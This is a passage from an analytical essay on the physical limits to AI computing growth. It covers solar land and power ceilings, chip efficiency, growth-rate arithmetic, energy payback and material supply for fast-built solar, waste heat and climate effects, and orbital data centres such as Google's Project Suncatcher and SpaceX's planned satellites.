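| Round figure for a Blackwell site | 10^12 | 530,000 years | 3.9 million years |
| CMOS limit, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 | 110 years | 820 years |
| Landauer limit with ordinary logic and a reliability margin | 2 × 10^16 to 9 × 10^17 | 7 months to 26 years | 4 to 190 years |
| Forethought's Landauer-based estimate | 3 × 10^19 | 6 days | 7 weeks |

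More panel area could not make this computation practical with present chips. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, finishing in ten years would take 3 × 10^20 watts, about 1,800 times all the sunlight Earth intercepts. At Forethought's estimate of the efficiency limit, it would take about 11 TW. Solar farms covering 880,000 square kilometres, or 0.6% of the world's land, could supply that.

Increasing the power supply from 820 TW to 6,000 TW would shorten the computation about sevenfold, but it would require covering the forests, the ice and every gap between rows of panels. Improving efficiency from that of a Blackwell site to the CMOS limit would shorten it 4,700-fold without using any more land. For now, AI can still grow a great deal by using more area, because 820 TW is at least ten thousand times the power it uses today. But land limits the total power available, and more efficient chips would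 allow more computation within that limit.

Forethought's own limits rank in the same order, with about five orders of magnitude for energy and AI's share of it, six for chip efficiency, and about 13 for software that gets the same results from fewer operations. The software figure is the least certain, because it depends on guesses about how large future models will be and how efficiently brains learn. Better software is already part of the reason Cotra's forecast looks slow. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 review by John Crox, which found that Cotra had underestimated the growth of effective compute, a measure that counts better software as if it were extra hardware.

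### Food, wildlife and other energy use

In the version of *Galactic-scale energy* published by Resilience, Murphy follows his 7,000 TW figure by asking where people would grow food if panels covered every square metre of land.

Farms and panels compete for land much more than for sunlight. Clamons estimates in *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* that crops, timber and pasture absorb about 22 TW of sunlight, and wild plants and plankton about 240 TW. Together they use about 0.5% of the light absorbed at the Earth's surface. Lack of water or nutrients usually limits plant growth before lack of light does. Farmers therefore need land with enough water and nutrients, and Adeh and colleagues found that cropland also tends to be the best land for panels.

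Estimates that set land aside for food and nature are mostly far below the ones in the table of ceilings:

- Clean Power Research's *A fundamental look at supply side energy reserves for the planet* (2022) finds that solar panels could meet the world's energy demand more than 12 times over after allowing for land use, which is about 240 TW.
- *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) uses a limit of 200,000 to 1 million TWh a year for all renewable energy, an average of 23 to 114 TW.
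- Empa, a Swiss research institute, calculates that the Earth system and food production need 99.96% of the incoming energy. The remaining 0.04% is about 70 TW.
- Dupont, Koppelaar and Jeanmart (2020), in *Global available solar energy under physical and energy return on investment constraints*, also take into account how much energy a solar plant returns for the energy spent on building it. *Constraints on Terrestrial Solar* summarises their result as about twice present energy use, or some 36 TW.

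*What future for the Anthropocene?* (2015) suggests a much higher figure, with the major deserts supplying 500 to 1,000 TW without much effect on farming. At the density of real solar farms, even 500 TW would take 42 million square kilometres, more than four times the area of the Sahara. The estimate must assume much denser panels or much more desert than developers could realistically use.

*Can renewable energy power the future* (2016) notes that published estimates of renewable potential vary 100-fold. It argues that renewable sources probably can't meet even existing demand, partly because ecosystems need so much of the land. The disagreement is mainly about how much land to protect and how much energy will go into storage and construction, so measuring sunlight more accurately would not settle it.

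People's other energy needs would take a small share of the higher estimates but most of the lowest. Kopparapu and colleagues cite research suggesting that human well-being may peak at about 75 gigajoules per person per year. At that rate, ten billion people would need 24 TW, which is 3% of 820 TW but two thirds of Dupont and colleagues' result. The 12 TW left under Dupont and colleagues' estimate would still be more than a hundred times what AI uses now.

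Some other uses of solar power could need much more land. Handmer estimates that making enough synthetic fuel for everyone to use as much oil and gas as the average American would take about 2 billion acres (8 million square kilometres) of solar farms, or 5% of all land.

Building in deserts would only partly ease the competition for land. Kopparapu and colleagues model the panels in the Sahara, but warn that no large area of the Earth is uninhabited and that desert ecosystems are extremely fragile. They also expect covering 23% of the world's land, an area about the size of Africa, to inevitably harm the climate and local environments. Capellán-Pérez, de Castro and Arto (2017), in *Assessing vulnerabilities and limits in the transition to renewable energies*, expect a shift to renewable energy to intensify competition for land around the world, even without planet-scale computing.

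Farms and panels can share some land, since many crops grow better with some shade and sheep can graze between the rows of panels. Panels can also go on roofs and car parks. Changes in diet could free far more space. Clamons cites an estimate that a switch to plant-based diets would cut the need for arable land by 75%.

### Whether computing could outbid farmland

Handmer argues that AI companies could afford almost any rural land. He estimated that a 1-gigawatt data centre and its solar plant would cost $60 billion and cover 20,000 acres, or $3 million an acre. A company that spent 3% of that budget on land could pay around $100,000 an acre, more than the price of nearly all land outside major cities. Handmer concludes that advanced AI would create an extremely strong economic incentive to cover the whole world, including the oceans, with solar panels, and that people should think about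 how they want this to happen.

Current prices support the first part of the argument. At 12 watts per square metre, an acre of solar farm averages 49 kilowatts, enough to run and cool about 49 H100s. At the rate Newkirk and colleagues use, $2.40 an hour per chip, those chips would rent for about $1 million a year, ten times Handmer's price for the land. Most of that income has to pay for the chips, but even a small fraction of it would exceed what a farmer could offer for the land.

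The same prices could not hold if solar panels covered half of the world's land. At $2.40 an hour, the chips that 820 TW could power would rent for about $17 quadrillion a year, more than a hundred times the world's current annual output. Computing would have to become far cheaper, or the economy far larger. If customers spent a sum equal to all of today's world output on computing, the income would average only about $6,500 an acre per year, and it would have to cover chips, panels and batteries before anything was left to pay for the land.

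Farmland would also become more expensive as panels replaced crops. People can't cut back much on food, so a shortage would raise food prices and let farmers bid more for the remaining land. Computing companies could use deserts first and floating platforms later, so the cost of a floating platform would limit what they would pay for a field, unless being closer to power lines, workers or customers was worth the extra money.

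Governments can override the market by protecting farmland or nature reserves, as many already do. It is hard to predict whether they would keep doing so, because a country that kept solar panels off this land would lose tax revenue and computing power to countries that allowed them.

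## Build speed, materials and heat as earlier limits

Solar farms on half of the world's land could supply about 820 terawatts (TW), roughly 15,000 times the average power data centres used in 2025. Growth could stop far below that level, because panels take time, energy and raw materials to make, and all the electricity ends up as heat.

### How many doublings remain

Data centres used an average of 55 gigawatts in 2025. Their power use would reach 820 TW after just under 14 doublings, and 6,000 TW, the estimate for panels on all land without gaps, after just under 17. Even the full 173,000 TW of sunlight that Earth intercepts is fewer than 22 doublings away.

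The table shows how long this would take at three growth rates. The slowest, 15% a year, is close to the IEA's forecast for data centres up to 2030. The middle rate is for AI alone. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that AI's electricity demand doubles every two to three years, based on American use of 53–76 TWh in 2024 and a projected 165–326 TWh in 2028. The fastest, a doubling every year, is the rate at which the power draw of the largest training runs has grown.

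| Power | Doublings | 15% a year | Doubling every 2.5 years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 820 TW | 13.9 | 69 years | 35 years | 14 years |
| 6,000 TW | 16.7 | 83 years | 42 years | 17 years |
| 173,000 TW | 21.6 | 107 years | 54 years | 22 years |

The growth rate matters much more than the amount of land. At 15% growth a year, a sevenfold increase in power, from 820 TW to 6,000 TW, takes only 14 more years.

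Handmer wrote in 2024, without giving a calculation, that at current rates of progress solar panels would cover the whole world, oceans included, in about 20 years. Good commercial panels covering the entire surface would produce about 19,000 TW on average. Data centres used an average of 47 GW in 2024, so their power use would have to double every 13 months for two decades to reach that level. The power draw of newly sold AI chips has recently grown almost as fast, at about 1.8-fold a year.

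Solar power grows much more slowly. The world's solar panels produced an average of about 0.24 TW in 2024, and their output has recently doubled about every three years. At that pace, reaching 19,000 TW would take nearly 50 years. To meet Handmer's date, the solar industry would have to speed up to the growth rate of AI chips and sustain it until the end, covering half of the planet in the final 13 months.

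### A formula for the time to each limit

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, by Robert Nachtrieb of MIT's business school and Steven Smith of the rocket company Blue Origin, generalises this arithmetic. If energy use grows at a constant rate, the time it takes to reach a limit is:

t = k ÷ r, where k = ln(limit ÷ present energy use)

Here r is the growth rate and ln is the natural logarithm. The rate compounds continuously, so an r of 0.15 means growth of about 16% a year.

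The calculation starts from the world's present energy production of 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10^18 joules), an average of 20 TW. Earth intercepts about 8,600 times as much energy in sunlight, so k, the natural logarithm of that ratio, is 9.1. If energy use grew continuously at 15% a year (r = 0.15), it would reach this limit in about 60 years. After 67 years (k = 10), waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. The oceans' deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, holds over twenty million times the energy of all coal, oil, gas and uranium resources, but at this growth rate fusion would use it up in about 147 years.

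The arithmetic is right, but it applies the data-centre growth rate of 0.15 to the 20 TW that people use for all purposes, including heating and transport. Data centres use less than a three-hundredth of that. Nachtrieb and Smith report that total energy use has grown by only about 2.1% a year since 1964. At that rate, it would take more than 420 years to reach the solar ceiling. Data centres alone would reach it in about 100 years if they kept growing at 0.15 from their present 55 GW.

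The paper also simulates AI separately from everything else, with AI growing at 0.15 and the rest at 0.02. Panels then cover the Earth's surface around 2100. This is more reasonable than the 60-year figure, although the paper's number for AI's electricity appears to include all data centres. At those rates, data centres would not overtake the rest of the world's energy use until about 2070.

Both versions assume that rapid growth never slows. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, cite China as a precedent for fast economic growth, with sustained rates of around 10% a year and brief peaks of around 15%. Growing at 16% a year for sixty years would far exceed that precedent. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow AI down, including higher electricity prices, more efficient chips and a shortage of training data, but the formula includes none of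 them. Halving the growth rate would double the time to reach the ceiling, while raising the ceiling tenfold would add only 15 years.

A distant limit also does little to prevent a short burst of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu judged it unlikely that shortages of land or energy would stop AI from raising economic growth to 30% a year, because both leave room for at least a hundredfold expansion. At 30% a year, the economy would take about 18 years to grow a hundredfold.

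### The energy needed to build more panels

The formula's starting figure covers all energy production, including what builders and factories use. David Rosenthal misreads it in a blog post, *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), when he objects that the formula counts the energy to run data centres but not the energy to build more of them each year. But the energy needed for construction does limit how fast solar power can grow.

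Energy payback time is how long an energy system must run to produce the energy that was used to build it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. If all the output went into making more panels, two simple rules would apply:

- Fastest growth rate = 1 ÷ payback time
- Shortest doubling time = 0.69 × payback time

Today's silicon panels on solar farms take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, so if all their output went into making more panels, they could double at most every eight months. The share of output needed for slower growth is the growth rate multiplied by the time panels take to generate that energy. At 15% growth a year, making new panels would take about 14% of the electricity. At the pace needed to meet Handmer's date, it would take 65%, leaving about a third for computers and everything else.

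Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, studies how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American statistics on what each industry buys from the others and how much equipment it needs. He finds that such an economy could double in about a year with present production methods, and he gives the same figure in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

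An economy powered by solar panels would grow more slowly. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder first estimates a maximum growth rate of 0.45 a year for solar with four-hour batteries, which means doubling about every 18 months. Even this rate is optimistic, because four hours of storage would not last a night. He later calculates a payback time of 1.6 years for solar electricity, the longest of any industry he lists, and a doubling time of at least 1.4 years for the whole economy.

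That would be fast enough for Handmer's 20-year timeline. The world's present energy use of 20 TW is about ten doublings short of 19,000 TW, so a fully automated solar economy could cover the planet in roughly 14 years if it reinvested everything it produced. His timeline is therefore physically conceivable, but only after robots can do nearly all physical work, which is very different from "current rates of progress". People would also want to consume some of the output, which would slow growth. In one example, Binder finds that consumption, construction delays and harder mining together lengthen a fully automated economy's doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.2.

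Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder's work shows that such an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, because the statistics describe how much steel goes into a machine tool but can't show whether robots will be able to run a steelworks, or whether governments will let them.

### A solar farm designed to last one year

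Binder then asks how much faster solar power could grow if engineers designed it for rapid expansion. Most of the material in today's panels is there so they survive 25 years outdoors. If the number of panels doubles every few weeks, a panel that lasts one year is good enough.

His design looks more like the plastic sheeting farmers lay over soil than a normal panel. Robots would roll it out on the ground and fix it with steel staples. Two light-absorbing layers of perovskite, each half a micrometre thick, sit between sheets of plastic, and the whole panel weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Making the panel takes 4.1 megajoules per square metre. At an average output of 40 watts per square metre, the same as the idealised panel in the earlier examples, it would generate that much energy in 28 hours.

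The equipment around the panel takes more energy to make than the panel itself. It includes cables, converters, a long-distance power line and batteries for the night. Binder chooses iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, but take very little energy to make.

| Distance to the user | Payback time with storage | Payback time without storage |
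|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 4.3 days | 1.7 days |
| 100 km | 4.8 days | 2.7 days |
| 500 km | 7.2 days | 6.7 days |
| 1,000 km | 10.4 days | 12.3 days |
| 3,000 km | 28.4 days | 43.1 days |

Over long distances, storage shortens the payback time. A line without storage has to carry the midday peak, which takes about 2.5 times as much metal as carrying the same energy at a steady rate. Developers can build data centres next to the panels, which cuts the payback time by more than half compared with supplying a user 1,000 kilometres away.

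Factories take energy to build as well. In a slow-growing economy this hardly matters, since a smelter spreads its construction energy over decades of output. In a fast-growing one, most factories are new and have produced very little. Binder accounts for this by making the payback time longer as growth speeds up:

Payback time = 10.4 days + 154 × growth rate per day

The first number is for panels 1,000 kilometres away with storage, and the second comes from the energy needed to build 36 kinds of plant. Aluminium smelters account for almost a third of the second number. Since the growth rate can't exceed 1 divided by the payback time, solving the equation gives a maximum of about 5.4% a day, or a doubling every 13 days. At that rate, the average factory would be 19 days old.

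Including the time needed to process materials and build the factories lengthens the shortest doubling time to 16 days. Across Binder's four main designs, with and without storage and long-distance lines, it ranges from 9 to 23 days. Even if transport and waiting added as much as 12 days at every step in the supply chain, it would stay between about ten days and a month.

If solar power doubled every 16 days, it could grow from the present consumption of data centres to 820 TW in about seven months. By then, energy payback would no longer be the main limit. Binder expects that robots, vehicles and computer chips could be harder to multiply, because their supply chains are longer and their factories more complicated. This is a large gap in the estimate for AI, since extra electricity is no use without chips.

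The design also relies on several things that nobody has yet shown at scale:

- Perovskite tandem panels would have to reach 25% efficiency in mass production and survive a year outdoors. The laboratory record for this kind of cell is about 28%.
- A battery catalyst that has lasted hundreds of hours in tests would have to last a year. Binder's fallback is a simpler catalyst that lowers the batteries' efficiency to about 50%.
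- Robots would have to mine, manufacture and install everything with almost no idle time.

Binder developed the design with help from Anthropic's Claude models, which also estimated the size and build time of the factories. He warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously but considers a payback of around ten days fairly robust, because the energy is spread over many components. As a check, he repeated the calculation with the amount of equipment in present factories and got a doubling time of 32 days.

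Weather is a bigger omission, because the batteries in the design hold about 12 hours of output, enough for a night in a sunny place but not for several cloudy days. In the off-grid simulations for the American Southwest, running without generators took up to twice the average area of panels. Doubling the panels and cables would still leave the payback time at a few weeks, so allowing for weather changes the land requirement more than the speed.

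### When the materials run short

Thin panels take little material per square metre, but a year's worth of them at planetary scale takes a very large amount. Binder compares the amount of each element his system needs with world reserves, the deposits that companies can mine profitably now. The last column shows the reserves divided by the amount needed per terawatt.

| Element | Needed for 1,000 TW (million tonnes) | World reserves (million tonnes) | Power at which reserves run out |
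|---|---|---|---|
| Cesium | 3.1 | at most 0.19 | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 91 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 12 | 6 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 259 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 884 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Lead | 61 | 95 | 1,600 TW |
| Iron | 27,500 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

Binder rounds the limits for cesium and iodine, which both go into the perovskite, to about 100 TW and puts tin's at about 1,000 TW. With or without the rounding, cesium and iodine run short after two doublings of the world's present energy use. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though it would cost more, and Binder thinks a perovskite without cesium should be possible. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a Forethought interview about the series, he argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier to growth.

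That is fair for cesium and iodine, but Binder is too optimistic about copper. He expects it to become a problem only once panels cover most of the land. But covering all land would take about 5,300 million tonnes of copper, and he puts total resources, including deposits too poor to mine today, at 1,500 million tonnes. Those resources would run out at 1,700 TW, with panels on a little over a quarter of the land. Engineers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, as power companies already do in overhead lines, but the cables would be thicker.

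The comparison also counts each panel only once, but the panels last just a year, so the owners would have to recycle nearly all the material or mine the same amount again every year. At 820 TW, the plastic sheets alone would weigh about 1.4 billion tonnes, roughly three times the world's current annual plastic production. Longer-lasting panels would avoid most of this, so an economy that had stopped growing would probably go back to them.

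### Heat from fuels

Nearly all the electricity that a data centre uses becomes heat almost immediately. Whether this heat warms the planet depends on how the electricity was generated. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, point out that solar and wind power redirect energy that would have become heat anyway, while fossil fuels and nuclear fission release stored energy. Fusion also releases stored energy. A nuclear plant adds about three watts of heat for every watt of electricity, because about two thirds of the reactor's heat escapes at the plant.

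An extra 1,000 TW of heat would warm the Earth by an estimated 0.5°C. Spread over the Earth's surface, that heat is about 2 watts per square metre. The ground and air together absorb about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and radiate the same amount back to space, so they would have to radiate 0.8% more. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so this takes a temperature increase of only 0.2%. The Earth radiates to space as if its temperature were about 255 kelvin, and 0.2% of that is 0.5°C.

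Feedbacks make the actual warming larger. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has the same effect as adding about 3.9 watts per square metre. Climate scientists' best estimate is that this doubling eventually warms the Earth by 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. At the same ratio, 1,000 TW would cause about 1.5°C of warming, with a range of 1.3 to 2°C.

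| Added heat | Per square metre of Earth | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW (all present energy use) | 0.04 W | 0.01°C | 0.03°C |
| 100 TW | 0.2 W | 0.05°C | 0.15°C |
| 1,000 TW | 2 W | 0.5°C | 1.5°C |
| 6,000 TW | 12 W | 3°C | about 9°C |

The last figure is only a rough guide, because feedbacks may change strength in a much hotter climate. At today's scale, direct heat is a minor problem compared with greenhouse gases. The carbon dioxide from burning a fuel traps far more heat over centuries than burning it releases.

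The boiling point is a poor choice of limit. *The Kelvin Limit* notes that 67 years is an upper bound, because Earth would become uninhabitable long before its surface reached 100°C. By the same formula, added heat would grow from 20 TW to 1,000 TW in 26 years.

The 67-year estimate is also slightly too long, even if its other assumptions hold, because Nachtrieb and Smith start from 255 kelvin, which leaves out the greenhouse effect. The surface averages about 288 kelvin (15°C). Starting there, and assuming that the greenhouse effect traps the same share of the heat as now, shortens the time to boiling to 62 years. Their simulation ignores the heat limit. It has fusion meeting demand until the deuterium runs out in 2200, but data centres growing at 0.15 would have heated the surface to boiling point by about 2130.

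Zhu and Zhu suggest that AI could make up for its own heat by reducing waste elsewhere, for example by planning better routes for cargo ships. This could work while AI is a small part of energy use, but it can't offset 1,000 TW, because even ending all other human energy use would save only about 20 TW. They also describe the Earth's ability to shed heat as close to its maximum, which is misleading because a warmer planet radiates more, so there is no fixed maximum. The practical limit is how much warming people and ecosystems can stand.

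### Heat from dark panels

Solar power adds some heat, because panels are usually darker than the ground they cover. Pale desert sand reflects about 35% of sunlight and a panel about 10%. With 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, each square metre of panel absorbs 50 watts that the sand would have reflected and produces 40 watts of electricity, so it adds about 1.25 watts of heat for each watt it generates.

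| Source | Heat added per watt of electricity |
|---|---|
| Nuclear plant | about 3 W |
| Solar panels on pale desert | about 1.25 W |
| Solar panels on cropland that reflects 20% | about 0.5 W |
| Solar panels on the ocean | about zero |

Solar panels on cropland generating 820 TW would add about 400 TW of heat and warm the Earth by about 0.6°C. These figures are slightly high, because clouds and air would have stopped some of the light reflected by the cropland from leaving the planet. Nuclear plants supplying the same electricity would add about 2,500 TW of heat and warm the Earth by almost 4°C. Solar power therefore has a clear heat advantage over nuclear at very large scales, and more efficient panels would increase it because they need less dark surface for the same output.

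Very large desert farms would also change the weather. In 2018 a team led by Yan Li simulated wind and solar farms covering the Sahara. The panels darkened the surface, which warmed the air and made it rise, drawing in moist air from the surrounding region. The wind turbines had a similar effect by slowing the wind. Rainfall more than doubled, with the largest increases in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the desert. Plants then spread, which darkened the ground further and brought more rain.

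More rain in the Sahara could mean less elsewhere. In 2021, Zhengyao Lu and colleagues simulated solar farms alone. In their model, covering a fifth of the Sahara with panels warmed the desert by about 1.5°C and the planet by 0.16°C, close to the roughly 0.15°C from the simple reflectivity calculation. It also shifted the tropical rain belts and dried the Amazon. Covering half of the desert raised the global warming to 0.39°C.

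These results come from individual climate models, and rainfall is one of the hardest things for such models to predict, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size. The local warming would be stronger if the data centres were built among the panels, because all the absorbed energy would then become heat there. If the electricity were sent out of the desert instead, about a fifth of that energy would become heat elsewhere.

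## Solar-powered computing in orbit

Elon Musk expects most AI computing to move into orbit, where solar panels get strong sunlight almost all the time and take up no land. In November 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, won permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. His argument depends on the claim that Earth can't supply the power AI will need.

### A terawatt on the ground

In Patel's *Elon Musk*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Musk argued that chip production is growing exponentially while electricity output outside China is almost flat. He concluded that "you can't scale very much on Earth", and confirmed that he was talking about terawatts. One terawatt is twice the average electricity use of the United States and 18 times that of all the world's data centres in 2025.

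At 12 watts per square metre of land, solar farms averaging 1 terawatt would cover 83,000 square kilometres. Patel gave Musk a similar figure, 1% of American land, or about 91,000 square kilometres. The table compares the solar farms' area with others. The Nevada figure is from the Census Bureau. The corn figure is based on the roughly 5.5 billion bushels of the 2024 crop that ethanol plants used and a yield of 179 bushels an acre, both from Department of Agriculture statistics.

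| Land | Area | Average output as solar farm |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farms for 1 TW | 83,000 km² | 1 TW |
| American corn grown for ethanol | 124,000 km² | 1.5 TW |
| Nevada | 284,000 km² | 3.4 TW |
| Sahara | 9.2 million km² | 110 TW |

Ethanol plants return about a third of the corn as animal feed, so growing corn for the fuel itself takes roughly 83,000 square kilometres, the same area as the solar farms. Sites in the Southwest running only on panels and batteries would need up to twice as much land, or about 60% of Nevada. At 1 terawatt, Musk's argument is wrong as a claim about physics.

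Musk's reply to Patel was mostly about permits and equipment. He doubted that anyone could get permits to cover Nevada, where the federal government owns about 80% of the land. He also said import tariffs on solar panels reach several hundred percent, and gas turbines are sold out through 2030 because only three companies cast their blades and vanes. These are serious obstacles this decade, but governments can change tariffs and permit rules, and manufacturers can build more foundries. Musk himself called solar on Earth a good option for developers with time to arrange land, permits and batteries.

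His best argument is that computing in orbit needs fewer panels, so factories could supply it sooner. At a 25% capacity factor, supplying 1 terawatt on the ground takes 4 terawatts of panels. If SpaceX and Tesla each reach their goal of making 100 gigawatts of solar cells a year, they would need 20 years to make that many. In orbit, where a panel averages about its full rated output, the same factories could supply a terawatt in five years. But the rest of the world makes panels too. If global solar output keeps doubling every three years, it will have grown by another terawatt by about 2031, though most of that will go to other users.

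Chips could run short before land or solar panels do. *To Boldly Go*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing takes 354,000 wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut chips (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026). A terawatt would take 21 times the annual output of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. Moving the computers into orbit would not ease a chip shortage.

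### Panels and radiators for one gigawatt

Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre. A satellite in an ordinary low orbit spends around 40% of its time in the Earth's shadow, so designers prefer a dawn-dusk orbit. This orbit passes close to the poles and follows the line between day and night, turning about a degree a day to keep facing the Sun.

Even these satellites pass through some shadow. Nishball and colleagues allow for up to 35 minutes a day, which looks too low for part of the year. At an altitude of 650 kilometres, a satellite makes almost 15 orbits a day, and for about three months of the year it spends up to 20 minutes of each orbit in shadow. Over the whole year, it loses only about 3% of its sunlight.

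At the 25% efficiency and 0.8 performance ratio used in the ground examples, a square metre of panel in orbit averages 1,361 × 0.97 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 264 watts, so one gigawatt needs 3.8 square kilometres. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026) calculates 15 square kilometres for 5 gigawatts, or 3 per gigawatt, which is lower because it leaves out eclipses and losses.

This is 6.6 times the output of a panel in a fairly sunny part of the United States. Musk gives a factor of five. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) gives a factor of up to eight for a panel at mid-latitudes. All three figures are reasonable, because the factor depends on how sunny the ground site is.

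Almost all the electricity turns into heat in the chips, and in a vacuum the satellite can lose it only by radiating it away. For a flat radiator that faces away from the Sun and radiates from both sides:

Heat shed per square metre = 2 × emissivity × σ × T⁴ − heat absorbed from the Earth

Emissivity measures how well a surface radiates, and is about 0.9 for a good radiator. T is the temperature in kelvin, and σ is 5.67 × 10^-8. At 60°C (333 kelvin), each square metre of radiator emits about 1,255 watts from its two sides. Subtracting roughly 110 watts of heat absorbed from the Earth leaves 1,145 watts, so shedding a gigawatt takes about 0.9 square kilometres of radiator. It would take 1.4 square kilometres at 27°C and 0.7 at 80°C, but hotter radiators make it harder to keep the chips cool. The solar panels need no separate radiators because they shed their own heat from both faces.

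| For 1 GW | Ground | Dawn-dusk orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Average sunlight | 200 W/m² | 1,320 W/m² |
| Panels | 25 km² | 3.8 km² |
| Radiators at 60°C | – | 0.9 km² |
| Solar-farm land | 83 km² | none |
| Batteries | 18 GWh (Vernon's 18 hours) | 0.33 GWh (20 minutes) |

Existing hardware falls well short of this. Nishball and colleagues report that the International Space Station's radiators shed 70 kilowatts from 325 square metres, or 215 watts per square metre. At that rate, a gigawatt would need 4.6 square kilometres of radiators, a larger area than the solar panels. The station's system also cost $340–500 million, so a gigawatt's worth would cost at least $4.9 trillion. The system is 30 years old and was unusually expensive, but radiators would still have to become far cheaper.

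### Google's Project Suncatcher

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe Google's design, Project Suncatcher. Their example has 81 satellites flying at an altitude of about 650 kilometres in a cluster with a radius of 1 kilometre. Each satellite carries solar panels and Google's AI chips, and neighbouring satellites stay roughly 100 to 200 metres apart.

The satellites fly this close together because chips that train a model have to exchange data constantly. The design requires links of about 10 terabits per second, while commercial lasers between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second. Faster equipment needs more light at the receiver. A beam spreads as it travels, so halving the distance quadruples the light received. In a laboratory test, the team sent 800 gigabits per second each way over a short distance.

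The cluster is held together mostly by gravity, because the orbits are chosen so that the satellites circle one another and return to nearly the same pattern on every lap of the Earth. The team calculates that correcting the drift caused by the Earth's bulge would require velocity changes totalling less than 3 metres per second a year for each kilometre a satellite is from the cluster's centre.

If each satellite produced 28 kilowatts, as SpaceX's current Starlink internet satellites do, the cluster would produce 2.3 megawatts. A gigawatt would take about 440 clusters.

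The team tested for radiation damage by firing a proton beam at Google's Trillium chip while it ran AI software. They expect a chip in this orbit, behind shielding equivalent to a centimetre of aluminium, to receive about 750 rads (a unit of radiation dose) over five years. The chip's memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, and no chip failed permanently from the accumulated dose at levels up to 15,000 rads.

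Temporary errors are a bigger concern. The beam caused an undetected calculation error about every 17 rads, which is roughly nine a year for each chip in orbit. For a chatbot, that means about one error in 3 million replies, which is probably acceptable. But a training cluster of 3,000 chips would have an undetected calculation error every 20 minutes, and a detectable but uncorrectable memory error about every 50 minutes. On the ground, a cluster of that size has a hardware failure about every ten hours. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave the effect on training to further study.

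The cost of computing in orbit depends most on launch price. A Starlink satellite weighs 575 kilograms and lasts five years, so at $3,600 per kilogram, launching it costs about $14,700 a year for each kilowatt of power. At $200 per kilogram, the cost would fall to about $810, within the $570–3,000 a year that American data centres pay for a kilowatt of electricity. The team thinks launch prices could reach $200 per kilogram by about 2035 if they keep falling by 20% each time the total mass launched doubles. Reaching that price would take about 1,800 launches of SpaceX's Starship rocket, or 180 a year.

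### SpaceX's million satellites

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, to launch up to a million orbital data centres. SpaceX described the system as a first step towards a civilisation that can harness the Sun's full power (quoted in FCC, 2026). It argued in its March reply to objectors, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), that it needs the satellites to meet surging demand for AI.

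The FCC approved the plan, now called Starmind, on 25 November. Boucher (2026) reports in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* that the approval came with conditions. The decision took ten months, far less than the wait for a large grid connection in the United States, which supports Musk's argument, at least on permits.

SpaceX's launch deadlines are loose. FCC rules normally require a company to launch half its satellites within six years and the rest within nine, but SpaceX asked for an exemption in its *Waiver Requests*. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, half by November 2038 and all of them by November 2040. Musk told Patel that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months, a period that ends almost five years before the deadline for the first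 satellite.

Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, describes satellites 70 to 75 metres across, orbiting at 500 to 1,002 kilometres. A million of them would produce only 1.3 to 1.5 terawatts even if each were a solid square of panels. The real design has a radiator in the middle and probably much less panel area, so the whole constellation may produce less than the terawatt that Musk considers out of reach on Earth.

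Only small computers have flown so far. Introl, which installs AI hardware, reports that the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100 in November 2025 and used it to train a model the next month. In orbit, that chip needs less than 3 square metres of solar panel. Marcy cites a report that the Chinese company Adaspace launched the first 12 of a planned 2,800 AI satellites in May 2025. Google plans a demonstration in 2027.

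### What orbit costs

Patel objected that energy makes up only 10–15% of the cost of running a data centre, so even free power would save little. Musk answered that the problem is getting enough electricity at all. He also argued that solar panels in orbit would be cheaper because they need little glass or framing and no batteries to supply power at night.

Nishball and colleagues compared the costs for 16 of Nvidia's B300 chips, drawing 30.5 kilowatts in all:

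| | Ground | Orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cost | $1.4 million | $4.1 million |
| Launch, included above | – | $1.6 million |
| Cost per chip-hour | $2.37 | $8.64 |
| The same, allowing for failures and radiation | $2.49 | $10.91 |

Even with free launches, the orbital system would still cost $2.5 million, so solar panels, radiators and the rest of the satellite also have to become cheaper to close the gap with computing on the ground. In the main scenario, orbital computing costs about 30% more than ground computing by the early 2030s and the same by around 2040. If growth on the ground stalls after 2028, as Musk expects, the costs are nearly equal by the early 2030s.

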